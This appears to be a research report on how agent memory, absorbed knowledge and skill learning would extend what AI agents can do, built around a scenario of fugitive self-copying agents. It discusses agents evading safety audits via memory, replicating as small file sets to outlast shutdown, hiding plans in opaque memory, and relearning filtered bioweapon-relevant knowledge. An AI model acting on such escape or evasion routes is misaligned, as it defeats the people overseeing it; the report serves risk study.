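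In 21 of the 29 compaction prompts that the researchers collected from widely used agent systems, developers ask for decisions or next steps. The researchers estimate that at most 67.7% of the to-do items had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. Removing unsupported entries raised the success rate from 76.8% to 82.1%, although it helped less in their other tests and slightly lowered average success in one. About 91% of the unsupported entries were correct, almost the same share as for supported entries, but an agent had no way to tell the wrong ones from established facts.

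These tasks took only about a dozen steps with the full history, and the researchers had to use small context windows to trigger compaction. The experiment therefore can't show how errors would build up over months. Compaction can also drop a user's instruction to confirm before acting. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) stress in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that this can happen without any attacker.

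A larger context window would delay compaction, but it may make the agent worse. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents fix up to 40 software issues one after another in a single session. Expanding the window from 200,000 tokens to a million let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, but all three models tested did worse. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 7.1 percentage points, falling below its score for the same issues in separate sessions.

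### What a lasting record gives a dangerous agent

Durable memory lets a plan outlast the session in which the agent made it. One copy of the agent can take over from another, and each can see what the others have already tried. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that sustained deception also depends on memory. An agent that hides a multi-stage plan while carrying it out has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. He warns that an agent could also use its memories to learn when safety audits tend to happen and what they cover, and so evade them.

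Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's model, in attacks that continued from one session to the next. The group's software tracked the state of each attack and combined results from multiple sessions. Claude kept its operational context across sessions over several days, so the human operators didn't have to reconstruct its progress before it resumed. It also recorded its findings and actions in structured text files, which let operators pick up the work after an interruption or hand it to one another.

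In the six-month example, an agent with no memory would lose track of the plan after one session. A copy that started up on somebody else's computer would have only its weights, which would contain no record of the project. It might arrive at the same goal again, since all the copies have the same weights, but it would start from the beginning every time. It might redo a job that another copy had finished, or give the computer's owner an explanation that contradicted the previous day's.

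The baseline agent would do better. It could read in its notes what the project was and roughly how far it had got. When the security team shut down a few copies in the second week, the others could check a shared list to see which were missing. But problems would build up slowly. By the third month, the copies would be working from summaries of summaries, and a guess from the fourth week might have been recorded as fact. If the notes listed a hosting company to avoid but left out the reason, a later copy might go back to it to save money. Patel's coding agent undid its own improvements in much the same way.

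With good durable memory, the copies would still know in the sixth month what they had decided in the first, why, and what had failed. They would waste less effort and contradict themselves less often. But if the searchers closed every route on the list, the copies couldn't use it to find a new one.

Space for the notes probably isn't the obstacle. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example with invented numbers, in which a model with a million-token window does ten tasks a day. The model keeps half the window free for work and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each task, so the space for notes fills up after 50 days. If it added only 100 tokens per task and kept the details in files it could look up, the space would last 500 days.

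### How much memory extends what agents complete

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 generally show that memory helps, but by widely varying amounts. In September 2025, Anthropic reported an internal test on multi-step searches. A memory tool combined with context editing, which clears old material from the model's context window, improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so it accounted for most of the gain.

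*HyMem* (2026) describes an agent with separate components for reasoning and for managing memory. Without the memory component, its success rate fell from 63.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 32.0% to 13.4% on another.

*MemoryArena* (2026) comes closer to testing plans that span sessions. Its tasks have linked parts, and the later parts depend on what the agent found out in earlier sessions. Chen and Paracha ran agents on it in five settings, including shopping, travel planning and physics. On average, the agents completed 10.6% of the tasks without memory, 14.8% with the full history in their context window, and 16.2% when a search tool supplied only the passages of that history most similar to the request. The advantage of the researchers' own system over no memory grew with the number of linked parts, as one would expect if memory matters more in longer projects. Results varied widely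 between settings. The full history raised success in physics from 30% to 50%, but in travel planning the agents completed no tasks with or without it.

The full-history agent ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, so a frontier agent might do much better. *Harness the Memory* (2026) used an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in two of the same settings and found the tasks remained hard with every kind of memory store it tried.

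Some gains that appear to come from memory come partly from feedback or advice. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 on a series of 12 mixed tasks with memory and feedback, and 0.52 with neither, so the difference includes the value of both the feedback and remembering it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) separates the two better. It gave an agent a second model as an adviser, then removed the adviser's memory bank. The advice still helped in some areas, but it was less reliable, and on airline tasks the agent did worse than with no adviser.

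Froger and colleagues tested whether an agent's history helps or hinders it on ordinary tasks that it can solve without memory. They compared separate sessions with one long session in which the conversation and files carried over. The tasks included software issues and sequences of up to 20 personal-assistant tasks. At the normal context window size, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in one long session as in separate ones, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three put in less effort in the long session, producing 20–60% less output.

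They also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average score on the software issues barely changed, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A fugitive agent can't survive many serious mistakes, so this drop in consistency might matter more than the average score.

Training can reduce the problem. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model on sequences of assistant tasks, then tested it on the software issues, which the training hadn't included. It scored 6.0 points lower in one long session than in separate ones, compared with 21.9 points lower when the same model had been trained on the assistant tasks one at a time. A developer can therefore make a frozen model better at handling its own past by training it differently before release. Better durable memory could arrive in an ordinary model upgrade, even if no one has solved how to update weights during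 use.

### Copying an agent as a set of files

An agent whose memory is in files can also hand its work to a copy on another computer. *Personality Self-Replicators* (Egg Syntax, 2026) describes this risk for agents like those built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, define an OpenClaw agent's personality and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, whereas the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte. To replicate, an agent could copy its text files to a new server and leave the weights where they were. The copy would send its requests to a model over the internet, as the original did. The agent could also copy its history and to-do list, and the upload would still take about a second.

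In a harmless case, a user tells her agent to copy itself, and it sets up a server and starts the copy while she sleeps. The copy becomes dangerous when nobody controls it. Hosting companies could shut down its server, model providers could refuse its requests, and financial firms could cut off its money. But Egg Syntax thinks it might be very difficult to stop if it could run on an openly available model and on computers that no single company controlled.

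Egg Syntax considers this less severe than an AI stealing its own weights, and compares it to computer viruses, which are expensive but don't threaten civilisation. Egg Syntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. The fugitive agents in the six-month example could copy files far more easily than they could move weights. But they would depend on a model that somebody else could switch off, unless they found the computing power to run one themselves.

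Switching to another model may change the agent, even if its files stay the same. *Persona self-replication experiment* reports that pasting a conversation onto different weights doesn't reliably bring back the same persona, although the researchers got a convincing copy by also fine-tuning the new model. Know-how doesn't always transfer well either. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an experiment in which researchers took the memory Gemini 3.1 Pro had built up while playing the strategy card game and gave it unchanged to two other models. One model's average score rose by 84.5% and the other's fell by 18.1%, and neither won a game. A plan made up of names, dates and finished steps would probably transfer better than a personality or advice about a game, but neither experiment tested that.

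### Why memory alone is not enough

Durable memory preserves a plan without improving it, and a bad plan may do more harm if the agent sticks to it for longer. In one task sequence that Froger and colleagues ran, an agent wrote a small program to fetch a user's contacts, but the program stopped after 130. It stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across all three models, runs that used programs with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used programs that checked they had fetched everything. The researchers didn't assign the programs at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent with no memory would have had to write the program again, and might have got it right.

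However, a frozen model can reason about whatever is in its context window, so an agent that reads an accurate record of its failures may think of a better plan even if it has no other way to learn. Memory would then add little by itself but let the agent use abilities it already has. The card game results offer some support for this. The Decoder reports that an agent with structured memory won six of its ten games, while two public agents that kept ever-growing transcripts played five games each and won none. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions, but they had different scaffolds, so memory may not explain all of the difference in wins.

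Durable memory would add most to an agent that could already carry out each stage of a dangerous project and failed mainly because it lost track between stages. It wouldn't fix the weak strategic judgement and stealth that METR found in the agents of early 2026.

### Memory that overseers can read

The danger also depends on the form in which the agent stores its memories, which today is mostly text. Developers who use Anthropic's managed agents can export the memory files and control what the agents keep. An overseer can search such files for a hidden plan, or for notes that have made an agent behave unsafely, and delete them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a useful addition to reading an agent's reasoning, because a monitor could also check what the agent knows.

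DeChant gives another reason to intervene in memory. If someone removes a public fact from an agent, the agent may be able to find it again on the internet. Its own history usually isn't published anywhere, so once the record is gone, the agent can't look it up.

Opaque memory, like Agent-3's in *AI 2027*, would remove much of this advantage. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that when memories are stored as a model's internal activations, they are hard to inspect and individual facts in them are hard to edit. Overseers could still delete the whole store, but they would lose everything useful in it and might never find out what the agent had been planning. If many copies shared the store, one copy could leave a plan for the others without writing anything a monitor could read. Text files are easier for an agent to copy and use elsewhere, but *How might continual learning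 affect safety and alignment?* treats opaque shared memory as the greater worry.

DeChant proposes four rules for safe memory. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them. Agents now write and revise their own notes, which conflicts with the last rule. Memories could also become harder to interpret, even if developers keep them as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to write more useful memories, with a penalty for length, and acknowledges that this could make the notes dense and hard for people to read.

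These safeguards help against fugitive agents only after searchers capture a copy with its files. If the notes were in plain text, that copy might reveal the whole plan, and searchers would learn more from better records.

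## Persistent knowledge of facts learned after training

An agent can keep an accurate log of its own work and still not know that a supplier has gone bankrupt or that a law has changed. The baseline agent can look up such facts for the task at hand, but only when something prompts it to check. An agent has absorbed a fact if the fact affects its decisions without such a reminder. Suppose researchers discover that two common drugs interact badly. A pharmacist who has absorbed the news stops at any prescription that combines them, while one who relies on a good reference book catches the problem only when she thinks to open it.

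### Search, long contexts and weight updates

Search can draw on far more text than fits in a context window, including text published the same day. But it helps only if it retrieves the right passage, which it failed to do for the hotel booking that ignored a user's wheelchair.

A long context window lets a model see all the material at once, so it doesn't have to guess what to search for, but it may still use the material badly. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on new information in a supplied text, such as an unfamiliar system of rules. The best model in its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the texts averaged only about 10,400 tokens, so lack of space wasn't the problem. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models learn from these texts did little better than supplying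 the whole text. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

Weight updates store a fact in the model itself, so it takes up no space in the context window and needs no search, but the model may still be unable to use it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time but never gave the right answer when the same question came as a list entry ("Capital of X:"). Another model, which had first practised on unrelated facts in five formats, got the list entries right 97.7% of the time after identical training on the new capitals.

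Models also have trouble combining facts in their weights. Suppose a model learns from one document whom a singer married and from another where the spouse was born. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models completely failed to combine such facts unless they wrote out their reasoning. They sometimes succeeded without doing so when both facts had appeared in the same document or the same prompt. Today's agents reason in writing, so this matters less for them, but they still have to notice that the two facts are connected.

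Searching stored records can work better than updating weights. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an embodied agent (one that acts in a physical or simulated space) that could retrieve records of past experience succeeded 23 percentage points more often than a version with that experience trained into its weights, and 34 points more often than an agent with the same weights but no records.

### When a problem needs many facts at once

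Imagine an agent that looks after the computers at a medical warehouse. A manager asks it to install an update on Friday evening, and its files contain four relevant facts:

- The update takes the door-badge server offline for half an hour.
- The loading dock opens only while the badge server is running.
- A shipment of vaccines arrives every Friday evening.
- The vaccines spoil after fifteen minutes outside a refrigerator, and the delivery van doesn't have one.

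A search for the update finds the first fact, and a search for the badge server finds the second. Neither fact mentions vaccines, so the agent has to think to ask what comes through the dock on Fridays. An experienced warehouse worker who knew all four facts would object immediately.

A careful agent might still reach the vaccines, but each extra fact it has to find is another chance to miss something. If each search independently succeeds 90% of the time, the agent finds all four facts 66% of the time. If it needs twenty facts, it finds them all only 12% of the time.

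For one warehouse, the simplest remedy is to put every file into the context window. This gets harder as the material grows, and, as Lampinen pointed out, models struggle with many interrelated ideas in the window. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, considers the extreme case of an AI that invents new fields, each building on the last, without human help. He doubts that language models can do this. If they can, he thinks it would require changes to the weights, because the alternative is to keep centuries of unfamiliar knowledge in a context window. "No way is that going to work," he writes. However, causing a catastrophe could require far less new knowledge than inventing a field.

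### How deeply a model takes up an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can make a new fact work like the rest of a model's knowledge. They used false facts, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, they had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they stated the fact in a prompt or edited the model's weights directly with a method meant to change individual facts.

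The direct edits worked poorly. The prompt and the training both led the model to use the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When an instruction warned the model that it had learned something false, or a second model argued against the claim over several turns, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Training worked less well for blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

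The facts that training implanted most deeply were plausible claims about events after the model's original training. The researchers' detectors, which check a model's internal activations for signs of falsehood, could not distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to keep up with the news, since most news doesn't contradict what a model already knows.

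But 40,000 documents is a lot of training for one fact, and an employee usually hears about a new spending rule only once. Slocum and colleagues also studied isolated facts, although absorbing the material should matter most for bodies of connected knowledge. An agent that had absorbed a mistake might also be harder to correct than one that had looked it up.

### What a dangerous agent would need to know

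Some of the information a dangerous agent would need is public and changes often. The fugitive agents in the six-month example would need to know current prices for computing power, each hosting company's identity checks, and newly published software flaws. They could find nearly all of this by searching. Absorbing it would help mainly with changes they had no reason to search for, such as a hosting company they had used for months starting to share customer records with investigators.

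Tacit knowledge of an organisation is harder to get. Staff know which alerts everyone ignores, whose approval is a formality, and which old test machine nobody has checked since spring. Web search can't find any of this. An agent working inside the company can search the company's messages and files, which may contain part of it, but has to learn the rest by watching what people do. The agent could save what it learns in notes, so storing this knowledge is less difficult than noticing what matters and recalling it at the right moment. The experiments with implanted facts don't test this, because somebody had already put the facts into words.

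The third kind is dangerous material that developers removed from the training data. Much of it may be in published papers, which an agent with web access can read. Whether reading it is enough depends on how well the removal works.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology documents that could be relevant to biological weapons. The strong version of their filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a second program in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

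The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions related to biological weapons. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities didn't suffer. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after their original training.

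Filtering information out of the training data did not stop models from using it when it was supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But none of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

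This result doesn't show that a model with access to a library is as dangerous as one that has learned its contents. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. They didn't test planning a project from hundreds of papers, which would be more like the warehouse problem.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power to about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as models got larger.

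Filtered models can also quickly learn what was filtered out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with a billion weights matched an unfiltered one on medical text after training on 100,000 tokens of it. When the model had also been trained from the start to do badly on medical text, it needed 2.09 million tokens. Both figures are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the tests differed. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which may improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested for specific facts.

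Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed virus data from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of words. Restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that one training run of the kind used against O'Brien's filter would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien's team expects obtaining the text to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset that team used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create.

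Not every developer removes such knowledge. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model from November 2026 with 501 billion weights. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data, but left filtering for individual harms until future models. Even thorough filtering might not keep out all dangerous knowledge, since models can sometimes infer things that no training document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data this way.

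### Would continual learning make filtering useless?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning would make filtering training data much less useful. A current model can read the filtered-out material while in use, but can only take in and connect a limited amount. An agent that kept learning could absorb all of it. A malicious user could also feed it the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning. If developers filtered out descriptions of their monitoring systems, an agent could likewise learn about those systems while working.

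Search has already made filtering training data less effective, because an agent that can open a paper doesn't need to have memorised it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it.

The reply is convincing for facts that fit into a single passage, but weaker for expertise spread over hundreds of papers. Someone whose experiment has failed may not know what to search for, while an expert who has absorbed the field may see the cause immediately. Filtering probably still offers some protection in such cases, but continual learning could remove that protection. Developers could respond by filtering what the agent retains, which would be much easier if it stored its new knowledge as text.

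### Where persistent knowledge would matter most

Better persistent knowledge would probably help an autonomous agent most in a long sabotage campaign inside an AI developer. The agent would need private, often unwritten facts, and its ordinary work would give it months to collect them.

In cases of misuse, persistent knowledge of new facts would matter most when the developer had relied on filtering the training data and the user lacked the expertise that was filtered out. It would matter less to the fugitive agents, because the facts they can't look up are mainly the searchers' private plans, and a better memory for facts wouldn't reveal those.

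Runaway AI research comes closest to the problem Byrnes describes, because each result builds on others that are too new to be in the training data. Retraining can add those results, so a model's difficulty absorbing them beforehand might slow the research between releases without stopping it.

Tacit knowledge could also speed up the gradual loss of human influence. Many people are hard to replace because they know how their organisation really works. If an AI learned this too, employers would have one less reason to keep those people in charge.

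## Skill acquisition through doing the work

An agent could know every rule in a company's handbook and still handle its fortieth order no better than its first. To improve with practice, it has to change how it works based on what happened on earlier orders. The baseline agent can do this only by writing instructions for itself, and in 2026 several research groups tested how much such instructions help.

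### From one attempt to a lasting skill

Suppose an agent has to combine price lists from thirty suppliers into one spreadsheet. It copies the prices, and an accountant tells it that the total is far too high. The agent discovers that some suppliers quote per box and others per item. It writes itself an instruction to compare each price with last year's and check the pack size if the two differ widely. When the next lists arrive, it follows the instruction and gets the total right.

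The agent attempted a task, judged the result, extracted a lesson, stored it and reused it. Good durable memory would help with storing and reusing, but mistakes in judging or extracting can do more harm than a lost note, because the agent will keep applying a wrong lesson. If the accountant had said nothing, the agent might have saved its original method as the one that works.

The most common place to store such a lesson is a skill file, which an agent loads when a task requires it. Experts write many of these files. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert-written skills raised the average success rate of 18 agent set-ups by 16.6 percentage points on SkillsBench, a set of tasks from areas such as finance, science and office work.

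An agent can also store a skill as a tool. A program that converts every price to a price per item would do the job the same way each time, so the agent wouldn't have to think about boxes again, but the program would also repeat any mistake in its code. Agents seldom write tools when asked for a skill. In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), at most about 1% of the skills that agents wrote included a program, compared with a third of the skills that people wrote for the same tasks.

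### How good are the skills that agents write?

SkillLearnBench (April 2026) has 20 tasks in 100 variations, including filling in court forms, planning trips and checking software for known vulnerabilities. Six models wrote skills for each task after seeing its instructions and one variation. The same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the skills on all the variations, so differences in results came mainly from the skills.

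| Source of the skill | How the writer worked | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | | 10.2% |
| Single pass | Wrote the skill without trying the task | 30.4% |
| Self-feedback | Tried the task, reviewed its own work and revised the skill | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | Questioned a teacher who had the human-written skill after each failed try | 27.5% |
| Structured process | Analysed the task, looked for unusual cases and ran automatic checks | 27.3% |
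| Human | Wrote the skill knowing the correct procedure | 74.5% |

Every method roughly tripled the success rate, but even the best combination of model and method closed only about 45% of the gap to the human-written skills. Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. When the models wrote skills in a single pass, the success rate was 38.8% with Sonnet 4.6's skills and 28.2% with those of the stronger Opus 4.6.

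Task selection accounts for part of the gap. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill and could solve at least once with the human-written one. The agents also had just one example to learn from, which is very different from a month on the job.

Agent-written skills helped most where one procedure fits every case, but a fixed procedure can make an agent worse when the next case doesn't fit it. In office tasks such as drafting offer letters, success rose from zero to 54% with self-feedback. In a group of two tasks, organising messy files and simulating temperatures, success fell from 17% to 4%.

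In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more experience to learn from. Six models worked through half the tasks in each of five areas, and five models turned the records of successes and failures into skills. The original models then used these skills on the other half of the tasks. They did better than without them in 75% of the combinations and worse in 25%. In simulated household chores, the skills made performance worse in almost half the combinations.

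The study also found that being good at a task doesn't make a model good at teaching it. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points on spreadsheet tasks from a skill it had written about its own work, but 14.7 points from one that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model at these tasks, had written about the same work.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that its agent scored 85.2% with skills it had created, 81.2% with human-written skills and 74.9% with no skills. But these figures cover only the 47 tasks for which the agent had created skills, so they may leave out tasks from which it learned nothing useful.

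### When an agent can't tell whether it succeeded

An agent that revises its skills without trying them out may make them worse. Guo and colleagues had six models rewrite expert-written skills thirty times. They told the models to find problems and improve the text, but gave them no task to try and no feedback on the result. Average success on SkillsBench was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after thirty. In a test of medical calculations, the models ended up doing slightly worse with the rewritten skills than with none.

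To find out what the rewriting removed, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic from scratch. Expert advice that appeared in all ten survived the thirty rewrites 84% of the time, compared with 23% for advice that appeared in none. The rewrites tended to remove advice that the models would not have written themselves. An agent's own lessons from an unfamiliar place would probably be just as vulnerable, since their value comes from being new to the model.

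Letting an agent try the task helps only if it can judge how it did. In an extra experiment with office tasks, Zhong and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds. Its success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply with self-feedback, but kept rising with feedback from a teacher. In the main comparison, however, skills written with a teacher's help did slightly worse on average than those written with self-feedback, and the agent ignored them more often.

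An agent may also confidently draw the wrong lesson. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. If it had saved that finding as a lesson, it would have carried its own mistake into the next experiment.

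Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to train a model to write good skills because a skill can't be judged by reading it, only by how well an agent later works with it. They therefore reward each edit based on whether an agent does better with the new version than the old one. This works if somebody can score the agent's work.

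Covert work is especially hard to score. A programming agent that makes a mistake usually gets an error message. But suppose one of the fugitive agents in the six-month example opens an account under a false name, and an investigator notices but decides to watch it for a while. The agent gets no sign that it was noticed, so it records the method as a success, and other copies start using it. This may partly explain why METR found agents so much better at work with easily checked progress than at stealth.

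### Learning from each attempt

Agents seem to learn less from one mistake than people do, and giving them more examples doesn't always help. When Zhong and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 one variation of each office task before it wrote a skill, the skills led to a 57% success rate. The rate was 23% with three variations and 28% with five. The researchers suspect that the model wrote vaguer instructions to cover all the cases and left out the details that had made the skill useful. They tried this with only one model and one way of writing skills, so other agents may do better.

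Training could also put a skill into the model's weights. The agent then wouldn't have to find the right file, and it might apply the skill to cases the file didn't mention. But somebody has to turn the experience into training material first. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated updates can turn passing feedback or an agent's own mistakes into lasting behaviour. A bad habit spread across billions of weights is harder to find and remove than a bad instruction in a skill file.

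### Can imitation produce a learner?

Language models get much of their ability from imitation, because they are trained to predict text that people wrote. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a context window could hold a whole new field of knowledge, also argues more generally that this training has limits for a frozen model. It can teach the model to imitate a person who knows category theory, or one who doesn't, but in his view it can't teach the model to imitate the process of becoming an expert well enough to use it in a completely different field.

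Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns a video game by trial and error, changing its weights as it plays until it becomes an expert. Suppose a developer trains a second network to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and then freezes it. Byrnes expects that the second network could copy the kinds of play it had seen but wouldn't discover much better strategies over millions more moves, whereas the original program might.

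The original program improved through millions of changes to its weights, each building on earlier ones. The frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its input. Its input passes through a fixed number of layers each time, which limits how many steps can build on one another. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run them, and a system that runs them is learning rather than imitating. He predicts that if developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and put textbooks on the subject in its context window, the model couldn't answer tricky questions that went beyond them. Nobody had done the experiment when he made this prediction.

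In the comments, one reader objected that a language model isn't limited to a single pass through its layers, because it can write down its conclusions, read them back and continue from there. He added that training by reward could teach it to write explanations that suit it particularly well. Byrnes replied that these notes are like more pages of a textbook, which the model has to make sense of again for each new word, using the same fixed weights. The reader still thought a near-future model might manage it. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as the invention of linear algebra, because models can do so much with ideas they already have from training.

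Another reader described a small network that had learned to imitate a strategy for choosing between gambling machines with unknown odds. Its training covered only 50 rounds, but it kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, though tracking which machine pays best is far simpler than learning a profession.

Another respondent shared Byrnes's doubts about context windows but would bet on a modest fix, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes's argument about imitation doesn't rule this out, since the training would change the weights. He still doubts it, because he doesn't think language models can come up with useful new concepts and train themselves on them without outside help.

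Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models could never become superintelligent. His argument also allows for many useful skill files, because an instruction to check pack sizes, for example, uses only ideas the model already has. The argument applies most strongly to scenarios in which AI has to develop a new field of science.

### Learning by the group

A group of agents might also learn even if no single agent does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies' spending on training for particular skills, such as using Excel, undermines predictions of human-level AI within a few years. He reasoned that this training is unnecessary if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

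Kokotajlo replied that a large group of AI agents could take over the companies' part. In his example, thousands of agents work for customers while other agents read the records of that work, talk to the customers and notice that weak spreadsheet skills are holding everybody back. These other agents decide that the group needs to learn spreadsheets, and they do the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work building practice tasks with automatic scoring. The group trains its model on these tasks and replaces every agent with the new version. The group gains the skill this way even though no agent learns anything while its weights are frozen.

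Kokotajlo accepts that such a group might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but it would have tens of thousands of copies collecting that data. If a person needs 1,000 hours of practice, the group would need a million, and 10,000 copies could complete those hours in 100 hours. Building the practice tasks and training the model would take more time, but the group might still learn the skill sooner than a person.

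This works best for skills that many agents can practise at once. Kokotajlo himself makes an exception for winning a war. In Patel's more ordinary example, only one biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in a particular way, so there may be too few slides to train on. Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients, but the millionth might see nothing the others hadn't.

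The group also has to judge whether it has succeeded. If GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its failed runs had gone into a scoring system, training would have taught every copy the same mistake.

### Research with skills from training

Frozen models are already good at some kinds of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether models could choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that the tested model's programming ability wouldn't affect its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

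Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. A model that took 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20 would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, doubled only about every 15 months.

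This progress came from new models rather than from practice on the job. Newer models are also better at learning within a single attempt, though that learning lasts only as long as the context window. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of computing in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

The models had the same trouble judging results that makes self-written skills unreliable. The best human experts started by rerunning the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely did this. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts had known the scoring method, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage.

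None of the 540 classified solutions contained an idea new to the published literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions didn't contain new ideas either, so the tasks may not have called for any. TasteVal also supplies the problem, whereas choosing one is a large part of real research.

Epoch AI's tests include more of that open-ended work. The group gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In the October results, the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, and each piece of work would still have needed correction. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. Hong and colleagues had removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on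 the first try.

Epoch repeated the test with six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

The two tests show that a frozen model can do a lot of valuable research before anyone works out how to make models improve with practice, particularly when the goal is clear and results come back quickly. Neither test shows whether a model would do its tenth task better than its first.

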